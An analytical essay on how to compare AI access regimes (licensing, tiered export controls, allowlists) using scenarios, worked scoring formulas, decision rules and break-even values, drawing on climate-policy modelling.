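Staff at AI companies may have access to things no customer does, including model weights, source code and unreleased models. Even a safety test can reveal dangerous information to the person running it. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes an earlier proposal from administration officials to bar foreign employees from frontier models at American laboratories. The officials left it out of the June executive order after the industry objected.

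By contrast, a presidential memorandum issued a week before the Commerce Department's June letter directed the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their most advanced models, including by assisting with personnel vetting. Homeland Security Newswire favours a published framework that would match the vetting to the risk of each person's access.

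Vetting by role is easier to enforce than a ban by nationality and probably protects the weights better. If 200 of a laboratory's 2,000 employees can copy the weights, the company can examine those 200 closely. A nationality ban would miss a dishonest American among them while excluding foreign engineers who never handle the weights. Deterrence also works better on staff than on distant customers, because most staff live where the government can prosecute them. It works less well on someone who plans to leave the country or whose family a foreign government can threaten, so background checks and limits on copying still matter.

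### The enforcement assumptions behind each regime

The table marks an assumption as data if a public record supports it, and as judgement if an analyst has to supply the estimate.

| Assumption about | Licensing | Tiered export control | Allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parties to check | A handful of frontier developers (data) | Relatively few large chip buyers, but possibly millions of model users (judgement) | About 200 organisations in June 2026 (data); many more as applications grow (judgement) |
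| Identifying who is asking | The authority knows every developer near the frontier (judgement) | Providers could not sort users by nationality at short notice (data); they could with more time (judgement) | Documents establish identity (data) and are a good guide to honest purpose (judgement) |
| Detecting a breach | The authority would notice a misleading test report or a switched model (judgement) | Between 10% and 80% of chip diversion comes to light (judgement, informed by known cases) | Logs reveal most serious misuse by approved users (judgement) |
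| Imposing a penalty | A fine or blocked release costs more than the developer gains by cheating (judgement) | Prosecutors can reach some sellers and middlemen (data), and this deters others (judgement) | The provider can withdraw access (data), and the user does not return under another name (judgement) |

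## Building a small set of scenarios

Assumptions about costs, participation and enforcement differ between regimes, which makes it easy to compare the regimes unfairly. Suppose an analyst models an allowlist with well-funded monitoring and licensing with hardly any, then finds that the allowlist stops far more misuse. The difference may come mostly from the monitoring, because a provider that serves everyone under a release licence could pay for the same monitoring.

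### How one assumption can decide the result

This example starts with 100 people who want to misuse a hosted model. Under licensing, anyone can sign up once the authority has approved the model, so all 100 get access. The allowlist here admits individuals who verify their identity, and it turns away 20 of the 100. Weak monitoring then stops a quarter of those who get access, while strong monitoring stops three quarters.

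| Misusers stopped, out of 100 | Weak monitoring | Strong monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 25 | 75 |
| Allowlist | 40 | 80 |

An analyst who compares licensing under weak monitoring with an allowlist under strong monitoring will find that the allowlist stops 55 more people, but most of that difference comes from the monitoring. Better monitoring under licensing would stop 50 more people, and switching to the allowlist would then stop another 5. If the analyst makes the changes in the opposite order, the allowlist stops 15 more people and better monitoring stops another 40. The choice of regime therefore accounts for between 5 and 15 of the 55.

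A stricter list would account for more of the gap. If it excluded 60 people at the start, the gap would be 65, and the regime would account for between 15 and 45 of that 65. The size of the gap doesn't show which case applies, so the analyst has to fill in all four cells.

The misusers' skill, the quality of the detection software and the monitoring budget should be the same for both regimes. The analyst can then calculate how many misusers each regime stops. Assuming the same enforcement rate for both would be a mistake because it would leave out the effect of screening people before they get access, as an allowlist requires.

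### Treaty comparisons in climate research

Climate researchers had a similar problem when they compared treaty designs. Meeting a climate target may be expensive because the target is strict or because few countries take part at first, and a single cost figure doesn't separate the two.

Clarke, Edmonds and colleagues (2009), in *International climate policy architectures*, describe how the Energy Modeling Forum, which organises joint studies by modelling teams, built ten scenarios by varying three factors separately. Ten models took part, some in more than one version. The teams combined three limits on greenhouse gases in 2100 (equivalent to 450, 550 or 650 parts per million of carbon dioxide) with two rules on whether concentrations could exceed the limit before then. They left out the combination that allowed concentrations to exceed the 650 limit temporarily, and ran each of the other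 five with both full and delayed participation. Under full participation, every country began cutting emissions in 2012. Under delayed participation, Brazil, Russia, India and China waited until 2030 and most other developing countries until 2050.

Delay made strict targets much harder to reach. With a limit of 450 that countries could exceed temporarily, eight of the 14 model versions found a solution under full participation, but only two did under delayed participation. All 14 versions could meet the limit of 650 even with the delay.

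The study also shows how failures can distort an average. Models that couldn't meet a strict target produced no cost estimate for it, so the published costs came from models in which cutting emissions was relatively cheap. An AI comparison would have the same bias if it averaged a regime's costs only over the scenarios in which the regime worked.

"Delayed participation" also assumed that late countries did nothing to prepare. Two of the models also tested what would happen if these countries agreed to their start dates in advance and could plan for them. The cost to the countries that had started first fell by about half. The length of notice before an AI rule takes effect may likewise matter as much as who has to follow it.

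By 2014 such exercises had grown, and Blanford et al. (2014) analysed one in which 18 modelling groups ran coordinated scenarios. Kriegler, Edmonds and colleagues (2014), in *A new scenario framework for climate change research*, proposed standard packages called shared climate policy assumptions, which state the goals of climate policy, the measures governments use and the obstacles to carrying them out. Separate background pathways describe how societies and economies would develop without climate policy. They explain that researchers cannot directly compare two models' cost estimates if one model assumes a single global carbon market and the other assumes a mix of regional policies.

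Kriegler and colleagues also give a test for sorting assumptions. A policy belongs in the background if a government would adopt it, just as strictly, in a world without climate policy. A renewable energy quota might belong there because the government wants energy security. If the government then tightens the quota to cut emissions, the increase counts as climate policy. They accept that some policies have mixed motives and that researchers will have to use judgement.

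Standard packages make studies easier to compare, but they can still differ in several assumptions at once. In the paper's illustrative set of four, the degree of global cooperation, its starting date and the sectors it covers all change from one package to another. A researcher who compared two of these packages could not attribute the difference in cost to the degree of cooperation alone.

### Separating the conditions from the rules

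An analyst can adapt Kriegler and colleagues' test to AI by asking whether a condition would still hold if the government adopted no access regime. If it would, it is an outside condition and should be the same for every regime. Examples are Chinese developers' progress, the quality of detection software and existing laws against computer intrusion. The length of a government review, the identity check and the list of approved users are rules, so they can differ between regimes.

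A budget can be partly an outside condition and partly a feature of the proposed policy. Suppose the government already spends $50 million a year on enforcement and a proposed licensing law would add $20 million. The analyst should treat the existing $50 million as an outside condition and count the added $20 million as a cost of licensing. The analyst should also ask what that $20 million would achieve if the government spent it on the allowlist instead.

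Some outside conditions may depend on the regime. An export control, for instance, might speed up or delay the arrival of a substitute. The analyst can start with the same arrival date for the substitute under every regime and record any adjustment. If the baseline is eight months, the estimate under an export control might be seven. Repeating the comparison without the adjustment shows whether that one month changes the ranking.

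The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Sort the assumptions into outside conditions and rules.
2. Give each important condition a low and a high value, using evidence where it exists.
3. Run every regime, and the baseline, through the same conditions.
4. Change one condition at a time and record any change in the ranking.

An analyst can use the same approach to find which part of a regime produces its effect, by holding the conditions fixed and changing one rule, such as the notice period in the June 2026 export control.

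### From eight combinations to four scenarios

Three outside conditions with two possible values each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. For example, a substitute might arrive after four months or after eight, monitoring might catch little misuse or most of it, and legitimate users might lose little or a lot for each month they wait. A fourth such condition would make 16 combinations, and a fifth would make 32.

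The essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* uses this structure for American strategy. It combines possible answers to three questions about the future, including whether AI progress will accelerate toward superintelligence, into eight worlds in which to test a strategy. This is partly meant to make hidden assumptions explicit.

Eight scenarios are hard for a reader to keep apart, especially with three regimes and a baseline in each. An analyst can reduce the number by keeping only scenarios that are coherent and plausible and that could change the ranking.

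| Substitute | Monitoring | Cost of waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight months | Strong | Low | Keep as the reference scenario |
| Eight months | Strong | High | Keep as "costly wait" |
| Eight months | Weak | Low | Keep as "weak monitoring" |
| Four months | Strong | Low | Keep as "early substitute" |
| Eight months | Weak | High | Score roughly before dropping |
| Four months | Weak | Low | Score roughly before dropping |
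| Four months | Strong | High | Drop as hard to reconcile |
| Four months | Weak | High | Drop as hard to reconcile |

**Coherence.** The conditions in a scenario have to fit together. Kriegler and colleagues give the example of a world divided into regional blocs, which could hardly have a global carbon market. In the AI example, an early substitute fits badly with a high cost of waiting, because if open-weight developers are only four months behind, users who have to wait can probably get a model that is almost as good. A hospital whose rules forbid Chinese models would be an exception, and an analyst studying such users should keep one of the last two combinations.

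An incoherent scenario can occasionally be useful as a limiting case. Kriegler and colleagues allow for an idealised policy that doesn't fit the scenario's background if it helps researchers understand the results. For example, a scenario with perfect monitoring, which nobody expects, would show the most that better monitoring could achieve.

Each scenario should be plausible, meaning there is some evidence that its conditions could occur, although people needn't agree on how likely they are. Most measurements of the open-weight lag support a range of four to eight months. A three-year lag is far outside that range and would make almost any restriction look worthwhile. An analyst who has evidence of a much longer lag for one capability should use the longer lag for that capability only.

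**Effect on the ranking.** A scenario that raises every regime's costs by the same amount doesn't help anyone choose between them. Each of the three changes to the reference scenario could alter the order:

- A high cost of waiting hurts an allowlist most if it lasts longer than a licensing review, because most users stay off the list while a licence lets everyone in after approval.
- Weak monitoring hurts licensing most in the example above, where the number of misusers stopped falls by 50 under licensing and by 40 under the allowlist.
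- An early substitute shortens the time in which any restriction can prevent misuse, which favours regimes that are cheap to set up and may make the baseline the best choice.

Changing one condition at a time can miss combined effects. Weak monitoring and an early substitute might together make the baseline the best option, even if neither does so alone. The analyst should therefore roughly score two of the combinations in the table before dropping them. If either produces a ranking that none of the four chosen scenarios does, it should replace one of the four that adds nothing.

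### Three visions of American export strategy

*The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) describes three strategies the United States could adopt for exporting AI chips, data centres and models. It could keep the most advanced technology within a small group of allies (control), sell it widely and quickly (diffusion), or trade access for concessions, such as better data centre security or less cooperation with Huawei (leverage). Winter-Levy, who interviewed dozens of people for the paper, calls these groupings "crude" and "stylized".

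All three approaches concern American exports and start with the United States in the lead. Their supporters agree that AI matters strategically but, as Winter-Levy shows, they disagree about much more than policy.

| Strategy | What supporters tend to assume | What could happen if they are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Major breakthroughs are close, and China cannot replace American suppliers | Excluded countries buy from China, and American companies lose sales |
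| Diffusion | AI spreads slowly through economies, and the American lead may not last | The United States gives away a decisive technology it could have kept scarce |
| Leverage | Buyers need American technology, and officials can judge how much | Buyers refuse the terms, or the United States gets too little in return |

The goals differ as well. Supporters of control want to preserve a military and technological lead, while supporters of diffusion care more about market share and the spread of American standards. If an analyst judges each strategy by its own supporters' goals, all three may appear to succeed.

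A fairer comparison would test the strategies against the same goals in four scenarios, based on whether AI advances quickly or slowly and whether China can supply comparable technology. The case for control is strongest if progress is fast and China cannot supply an alternative. Diffusion looks best if progress is slow and China is competing for the same customers. Leverage depends heavily on Chinese supply, because a buyer with a good alternative can refuse American conditions. It also depends on the pace of progress, because bargaining takes time. Microsoft, for example, complained repeatedly about how long it took to get licences for its partnership with the Emirati company G42.

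This separation also shows what would change people's minds. Someone who supports control because they expect a breakthrough within a few years might prefer diffusion if they came to expect decades of gradual change. Their disagreement with supporters of diffusion is mainly about the forecast. Someone who would support control in all four worlds disagrees with supporters of diffusion about goals or how well controls work.

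An analyst should split the assumption about Chinese supply into two separate conditions, one for models and one for chips. Winter-Levy mostly discusses whether China can export chips and build data centres abroad. DeepSeek published R1 the month after his paper appeared, and a buyer could download a Chinese model without any Chinese chips.

Real policies can combine the three visions. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the Biden rule as an attempt to balance control, the promotion of American products, and leverage in deals with other countries. A policymaker therefore could not judge how that rule would have performed from a score for "control".

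### MIRI's four scenarios

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare broader responses to AI that would substantially outperform human experts in every cognitive task. They wrote the research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI. It has four scenarios:

- **Light-Touch.** Companies keep developing AI with little government control.
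- **US National Project.** The American government takes charge and races to build superintelligent systems.
- **Threat of Sabotage.** Countries deter one another from racing ahead by threatening to sabotage rival projects.
- **Off Switch and Halt.** Countries build the technical and legal means to restrict dangerous AI development, then use them to stop work at the frontier.

MIRI's *Summary* of the agenda concludes that only the last of these avoids an unacceptably high risk of catastrophe. The comparison considers the same main dangers for all four: loss of control over AI, misuse, war between great powers and lasting authoritarian rule. It also relies throughout on Barnett and Scher's belief that such systems are probably coming soon and that catastrophe is likely on the present course. A reader who thinks AI will be easy to control, or that progress will stall, could rank the four differently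 without disputing anything about the policies.

Participation varies with the policy. An Off Switch works only if the leading AI powers cooperate, whereas a US National Project and a Threat of Sabotage both involve rivalry between them. Part of the Off Switch's advantage may therefore come from the assumed cooperation. If the United States and China trusted each other enough for an Off Switch to work, a national project might also carry a lower risk of war.

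A government choosing a policy can propose an international agreement but can't decide whether others will accept it. An analyst could therefore treat "seek an international agreement" as the policy and "the other leading power accepts" as an outside condition, then test what happens if the other power refuses, or signs and cheats. Cheating is a serious possibility to test because several of the hardware tools for verifying such an agreement are years from being ready. MIRI could reply that cooperation is the whole point of an Off Switch, so it makes no sense to remove it. That is a good answer if the question is which outcome would be safest, but a government choosing a policy has a different question.

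The Off Switch and the Halt are also separate decisions. MIRI's favoured path starts with building the infrastructure and leads to a halt later. A government could support building the means to stop AI development while disagreeing about when to use them, so an analyst should score the two stages separately.

### A few scenarios or thousands

A set of four scenarios can leave out the one in which a policy fails. Robust decision making is designed to find such failures. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as making better decisions without relying on better predictions. As an example, he describes a search for a mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies that would reduce emissions across many possible futures.

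The analyst builds a computer model of the problem and gives each uncertain condition a range of values. The computer then generates hundreds or thousands of combinations and tests every policy in each. The analyst looks for what the failures have in common, changes the policy to address it, and tests it again. The people who will make the decision or be affected by it discuss the results throughout.

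In a simple example, a licensing review and the arrival of a substitute model could each take any whole number of months from one to 12, which gives 144 combinations. In 66 of them the review takes longer, so honest users are still waiting for the new model when misusers can already get an equivalent. A better rule might end the review automatically once a substitute appears. Nobody has shown that the combinations are equally likely, so these 66 failures don't mean that the original policy has a 46% chance of failing.

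A small set of scenarios would locate this problem less precisely. If a review takes five months, testing at four and eight months would show that the result changes somewhere between them, but not where.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes applying this approach to frontier AI. He argues that policies built on a single forecast lead to gridlock when people disagree about the forecast and to overconfidence when they agree. Testing a policy across hundreds of plausible futures would remove the need to agree on one. Others have suggested open-source software that would generate tens of thousands of futures and that think tanks could adapt to test their own proposals.

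Mengesha's own proposal, a Scenario Response Registry, relies more on written plans than on simulation. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority could then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans before a crisis. Some organisations might have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised. For an access regime, the plans could show whether developers would restrict a model at the same time or wait for one another.

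The best argument for a small set of scenarios is that people can understand and object to it. Testing three regimes and a baseline in four scenarios produces 16 results. If an official thinks eight months is too long an estimate for a substitute to appear, they can find the scenarios that depend on that estimate and see how changing it affects the results. With 5,000 scenarios there would be 20,000 results, and the official would have to rely on the analyst's summary or learn how the model works.

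More runs also can't fix an important omission in the model. If the model leaves out distillation, it will be missing from all 5,000 futures. A small set of scenarios can have the same gap, but a reader is more likely to notice it when the whole argument fits on a page.

Lempert's account suggests a way to combine the two, because robust decision making ends by identifying the scenarios that matter for policy. An analyst with a working model can search thousands of futures for the conditions under which the policy ranking changes, then present three or four scenarios that fall on either side of those changes. Without such a model, the eight combinations and a rough score for each are a reasonable substitute, provided the analyst publishes which combinations they dropped and why.

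## Scoring the regimes: a worked example

This example compares licensing, tiered export controls and an allowlist for one hosted model over one year. The baseline is open release, in which the developer sells access to anyone from the first day. All the numbers are invented to show the method, so the results are not evidence about which regime would do best in practice.

### The formula

The analyst counts everything in points and needs six quantities:

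- *B* is the benefit that legitimate users would get from open release over the year, set at 100 points.
- *H* is the harm that misusers would cause under open release.
- *s* is the share of the benefit that legitimate users keep under the regime.
- *e* is the enforcement rate.
- *A* is the cost of running the regime for the year.
- *w* is the denial window as a share of the year.

Open release is worth *B* − *H*. Under a regime, as long as no substitute exists, legitimate users get *sB* and misusers cause harm of (1 − *e*)*H*. Once a substitute arrives, both groups can use it instead, so the benefit returns to *B* and the harm to *H*. Over the whole year the regime is worth

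*w*(*sB* − (1 − *e*)*H*) + (1 − *w*)(*B* − *H*) − *A*

Subtracting *B* − *H* gives the gain over open release:

gain = *w*(*eH* − (1 − *s*)*B*) − *A*

Here *eH* is the harm prevented and (1 − *s*)*B* is the benefit lost. Both end when the substitute arrives, but the running cost continues because the example assumes the regime keeps its staff and systems for the full year.

The formula treats all misusers as equally dangerous, so stopping half of them prevents half the harm. If a regime mostly stops amateurs and misses organised criminals, it will prevent less harm than its enforcement rate suggests.

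| Regime | Benefit kept (*s*) | Enforcement rate (*e*) | Running cost (*A*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 0.9 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Export tiers | 0.7 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Allowlist | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2 |

Under licensing, nearly all legitimate users get the model after a review, but so do half of the misusers. The allowlist keeps out most misusers and most legitimate users.

### Gains in four scenarios

The scenarios vary two outside conditions. Misuse under open release causes either 40 or 200 points of harm, and a substitute arrives either after four months (*w* = 1/3) or not at all during the year (*w* = 1). The likely lag is four to eight months, so the full year is a limiting case.

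With low harm and no substitute, for example, licensing gains 1 × (0.5 × 40 − 0.1 × 100) − 4 = 6 points.

| Harm (*H*) | Window (*w*) | Licensing | Export tiers | Allowlist | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | **6** | −9 | −36 | 0 |
| 40 | 1/3 | −0.7 | −5 | −13.3 | **0** |
| 200 | 1 | 86 | 87 | **108** | 0 |
| 200 | 1/3 | 26 | 27 | **34.7** | 0 |

The amount of harm affects the ranking more than the length of the window does. The allowlist comes first in both high-harm scenarios and last in both low-harm ones. A shorter window narrows the gaps between the regimes' scores but changes which one comes first only when harm is low. In that case, open release overtakes licensing by less than a point.

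That narrow result comes from the running cost. If the government could close the licensing authority as soon as the substitute arrived, a third of the cost would remain, and licensing would gain 2 points instead of losing 0.7.

### Three decision rules

No option scores best in every scenario, so the policymaker needs a rule for choosing. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) describes two steps. The first is to drop any dominated option, meaning one for which some other option is at least as good in every scenario and better in at least one. Almost everyone accepts this step. It removes no options here, though open release survives only because it beats licensing by 0.7 points in one scenario.

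The second step is to choose among the remaining options. Dominitz and Manski say there is no single best way to do this, and three common rules each give a different answer.

| Rule | Licensing | Export tiers | Allowlist | Open release | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average gain | 29.3 | 25 | 23.3 | 0 | Licensing |
| Smallest maximum regret | 22 | 21 | 42 | 108 | Export tiers |
| Best worst case, in absolute value | −74 | −73 | −65.3 | −100 | Allowlist |

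**Average gain.** Weighting the four scenarios equally assumes that each has a 25% chance of happening. Anyone with better evidence should use other probabilities and compare expected gains. Without such evidence, 25% may still be hard to defend, which is the main appeal of the other two rules.

**Maximum regret.** An option's regret is the gap between its gain and the best option's gain in the same scenario. When harm is high and no substitute arrives, the allowlist gains 108, so the tiers have a regret of 21 and licensing has a regret of 22. Neither has a larger regret in any other scenario. The allowlist's largest regret, 42, comes when harm is low and no substitute arrives. Climate researchers choose the option with the smallest maximum regret when they cannot agree on probabilities. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), for instance, selects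 an emissions policy this way across different model structures, and also tries the smallest mean regret. With equal weights, the smallest mean regret always picks the same option as the highest average gain.

Under the **worst-case rule**, the analyst judges each regime only by its worst possible outcome. The analyst adds *B* − *H* back to each gain, because a policymaker who fears disaster cares about total harm. Every regime does worst when harm is high and a substitute arrives after four months. The allowlist is then worth −100 + 34.7 = −65.3.

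The last two rules both focus on bad outcomes, and people sometimes confuse them. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that they agree only in special cases. If the analyst applied the worst-case rule to gains, the answer would change to open release, because its gain is always zero and each regime has a loss in at least one scenario.

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain why. The worst-case rule depends on the overall level of cost in each scenario, including costs that no available choice would change much. One disastrous scenario can therefore determine which option the rule picks, even if all the options do almost equally badly in it. In the example, the allowlist wins because it does 7.7 points better than the tiers in the worst scenario, although it does 42 points worse than licensing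 when harm is low and no substitute arrives. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) similarly finds that the worst-case rule is often too conservative for climate policy, and the regret rule less so.

Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing each cost between 0 and 1. The worst-case rule had an average cost of 0.343. The regret rule's average, estimated by simulation, was 0.329, only about 4% lower.

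### A weakness of the regret rule

Removing an option that nobody would choose can change the regret rule's answer. Suppose the policymaker rules out the allowlist for legal reasons. The best available gain in the third scenario falls from 108 to 87, which leaves licensing only 1 point behind. The largest regret for licensing becomes 1, against 15 for the tiers, so the rule now selects licensing instead of the tiers, even though neither regime has changed.

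Economists say that such a rule violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) describes this failure of the regret rule as well known. The rule can also be manipulated, which Anderson and Zachary worry about in the case of firms that propose projects to a public planner. In the AI case, an official who wants export tiers has a reason to keep an allowlist among the options, even if it has no chance of being adopted.

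In all four of this example's scenarios, 80% of licensing's gain plus 20% of the allowlist's gain is more than the tiers' gain. So whatever probabilities a policymaker assigns to the scenarios, either licensing or the allowlist has a higher expected gain than the tiers. The tiers are a reasonable choice only for someone who wants to limit regret for its own sake.

Scoring without probabilities still requires judgement, because the result depends more on which scenarios the analyst chooses. If the analyst left out the two low-harm scenarios, the allowlist would win under all three rules. The length of the window matters much less. Shortening the longer window from a year to eight months wouldn't change the choice under any of the rules.

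### Where the allowlist's lead comes from

When harm is high and no substitute arrives, the allowlist leads licensing by 22 points. Its higher enforcement rate adds 80 points, its greater loss of benefit subtracts 60, and its lower running cost adds 2. The formula adds these effects together, so the analyst can change the assumptions in any order and get the same result.

Giving every regime an enforcement rate of 0.5 reverses the ranking:

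| Enforcement rates | Licensing | Export tiers | Allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed (0.5, 0.6, 0.9) | 86 | 87 | 108 |
| 0.5 for all | 86 | 67 | 28 |

The allowlist's lead therefore depends on the assumption that it stops far more misusers.

Assuming equal enforcement rates leaves out the allowlist's screening, so a fairer comparison assumes only equal monitoring. Suppose licensing has no screening, and its enforcement rate of 0.5 comes entirely from monitoring that stops half of the misusers who get access. With the same monitoring, an allowlist reaches 0.9 only if it turns away 80% of misusers before they get access, because 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. An allowlist limited to large software producers might turn away that many. One that admits anyone with a valid passport might turn away only 20%, which would give an enforcement rate of 0.6 and a gain of 48, well below the gain from licensing.

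### Break-even values

A break-even value is the value of an assumption at which two options are equally good. The British government calls these "switching values", and HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* has a chapter on them. They are useful when nobody can estimate a quantity precisely, because people need only agree on whether it is above or below the break-even value.

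**Enforcement.** With high harm and no substitute, the allowlist gains 200*e* − 72, which exceeds licensing's 86 if *e* is above 0.79. To reach that threshold with the same monitoring as under licensing, the allowlist would have to turn away at least 58% of misusers at the start.

Let *p* be the probability that harm is 200 instead of 40, and suppose no substitute arrives. Licensing has an expected gain of 6 + 80*p* and the allowlist has one of −36 + 144*p*, so the allowlist is better if *p* is above about 66%. Two officials who put the probability at 75% and 95% should therefore make the same choice, while two at 60% and 70% should choose differently even though their estimates are closer. If a substitute arrives after four months, the break-even probability falls to about 59%.

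If the policymaker has a single estimate of harm and expects no substitute, open release is best when that estimate is below 28 points, licensing when it is between 28 and 145, and the allowlist when it is above 145, so tiered export controls are never best.

**The denial window.** With low harm, licensing gains 10*w* − 4, so it beats open release only if *w* is above 0.4 years, or just under five months. The realistic range is four to eight months, so better evidence about the lag could settle the choice in a low-harm world.

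The regret rule's choice of the tiers is the most fragile result. If the tiers' enforcement rate were 0.59 instead of 0.6, their largest regret would rise from 21 to 23 and the rule would choose licensing. Nobody can measure enforcement that precisely, so the analyst should report the tiers and licensing as tied.

### When honest users wait longer than misusers

The formula uses one denial window for everyone, but some people will find a substitute sooner than others. Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that a state agency or criminal group may be able to steal weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign release, while defenders with few resources often can't. A restriction may then delay the defenders more than the attackers it was meant for.

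Giving the two groups separate windows shows how much this matters. If *w*ₘ is the window for misusers and *w*ᵤ the window for legitimate users, then

gain = *w*ₘ*eH* − *w*ᵤ(1 − *s*)*B* − *A*

Suppose harm is 200, misusers find a substitute after four months, and legitimate users wait all year because their employers forbid foreign open-weight models. The allowlist's gain becomes 60 − 70 − 2 = −12, although it was positive when both groups waited four months and when both waited a year. Licensing still gains 19.3 points, because legitimate users lose so little under it.

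Commey builds a fuller model of this kind, with four policies:

- controlled access to a hosted model;
- early access for selected defenders, followed by public release of the weights;
- immediate release of the weights with default safeguards;
- immediate release of the weights with minimal restrictions.

Each group finds a substitute at a random time. In the baseline, this takes an average of about 1.05 years for sophisticated attackers and 1.43 years for defenders. Publishing the weights also adds a one-time penalty, which the worked example leaves out because it concerns a hosted model.

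The model also gives the chance that early access helps. If defenders deploy protection at a rate *μ*, attackers find substitutes at a rate *λ*, and public release follows after a time *τ*, the chance that a selected defender finishes first is

*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

where e is the base of natural logarithms, not the enforcement rate. With the baseline rates of 2.5 and 0.95 a year and a one-year head start, the chance is about 70%. With slow defenders (0.5) and fast attackers (4), it is about 11%, and even an unlimited head start would raise it only to one in nine. A longer allowlist period therefore does little for defenders who are slow to install their repairs.

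At Commey's baseline, early access for defenders does best, with immediate safeguarded release close behind. But each of the four policies comes first under some assumptions. Commey tested 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, and controlled access came first in 18.3% of them. That share fell to 7.7% with narrower input ranges and rose to 32.3% with wider ones. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities. Like the worked example, the model uses illustrative values, and Commey lists six quantities it needs that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated attackers take to find a substitute.

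### Other omissions

**Changing behaviour.** The formula holds the enforcement rate constant, but misusers can learn to pass an identity check. If the allowlist's rate fell from 0.9 to 0.7 halfway through the year, it would average 0.8, and its lead over licensing in the high-harm scenario with no substitute would shrink from 22 points to 2. Misusers may also look harder for a substitute once they lose access. Commey models this by letting each group choose how hard to search. Groups search harder if they value access more or find searching easier, and they then tend to find a substitute sooner. An analyst can approximate this with a shorter window for the stricter regimes.

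The total of everyone's gains and losses doesn't show who gains and who loses. In the same scenario, the allowlist prevents 180 points of harm, while refused users lose 70. If those users are mostly small hospitals and the people it protects are mostly customers of large banks, a policymaker may want to count the hospitals' losses more heavily. Licensing scores higher than the allowlist once each point lost by refused users counts for more than about 1.4 points. The analyst can publish this figure and let readers decide whether the losses deserve that much weight.

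**Concentration of power.** The formula omits the power that a regime gives to officials or developers. This is difficult to quantify, but a break-even value still helps. The allowlist would drop from first place to last if its effect on the concentration of power were 25 points worse than that of the other two regimes. Commey includes a penalty for rare but serious failures of controlled systems, such as political capture. Controlled access wins in 25.8% of combinations when that penalty is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 12.7% when it is in the highest.

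Whoever does the scoring may also leave out relevant effects. A developer that counted only its own profit would include revenue from scarce access, but might ignore the harm to strangers and the benefit access would bring to excluded defenders. Depending on the business, its scoring could favour too much restriction or too little.

### Weighted scorecards

Many policy comparisons use a weighted scorecard instead of a formula. The analyst scores each option on several criteria, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. The same assumptions about the three regimes give this scorecard:

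| | Licensing | Export tiers | Allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping misuse, out of 100 | 50 | 60 | 90 |
| Keeping benefits, out of 100 | 90 | 70 | 30 |
| Total with weights of 50% and 50% | **70** | 65 | 60 |
| Total with weights of 70% and 30% | 62 | 63 | **72** |

Moving 20 percentage points of weight to stopping misuse reverses the whole order.

The formula also contains weights. If no substitute arrives, *H* is the weight on stopping misuse and *B* is the weight on keeping benefits. With *H* at 200 and *B* at 100, stopping misuse gets two thirds of the total weight, and with *H* at 40 it gets 29%. The allowlist overtakes licensing on the scorecard when the weight on stopping misuse reaches 60%, which corresponds to a harm of 150. The formula's break-even of 145 is slightly lower because it also counts running costs. The formula's advantage is that people can dispute an estimate of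 harm with evidence about attacks and losses, whereas it is much harder to say what evidence would support a weight of 60%.

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes software that rates how strongly the text of an AI policy emphasises five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy. Each goal has its own weighted criteria. Under safety and security, for example, testing counts for 25% and whistleblower protection for 10%. In interviews with 24 experts, the team found that such weights were too abstract to criticise as numbers. It adjusted them using its own judgement and an analysis of existing policies. The team states that other weights would produce different scores, and it has published its code so that users can substitute their own.

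A small change in the weights can change which bill ranks first. Suppose one bill scores 80 for testing and 20 for whistleblower protection, another scores 50 and 90, and they tie on everything else. If testing has a weight of 25% and whistleblower protection 10%, the first bill leads by half a point. With weights of 20% and 15%, the second leads by 4.5 points.

The scores also depend on the scoring method. The software divides each policy into 200-word passages, measures how close each passage is in meaning to the definition of each criterion, and keeps the closest match. It gave the European Union's Digital Markets Act about 50 out of 100 for competition and 39 for industrial policy. Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the same law 100 and 2.5 on the same criteria.

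Carvão and colleagues say their scores measure emphasis, not effectiveness, so the scores are of limited use for comparing access regimes. Export controls, licensing requirements and limits on transferring technology all fall under a single criterion, so very different regimes could get the same score on it. The software also doesn't distinguish between promoting something and restricting it, so a law that abolished export licences could score well on that criterion if it covered them at length.

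The second instrument, from *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), relies on human evaluators and was designed to assess a country's whole collection of AI policies. It has 25 criteria in five categories. Evaluators score the parts of each criterion from 1, for a missing provision, to 5, for a fully specified one, and must cite the provision that supports each score. If they can't tell whether a provision exists, they leave the item unscored instead of giving it a 1.

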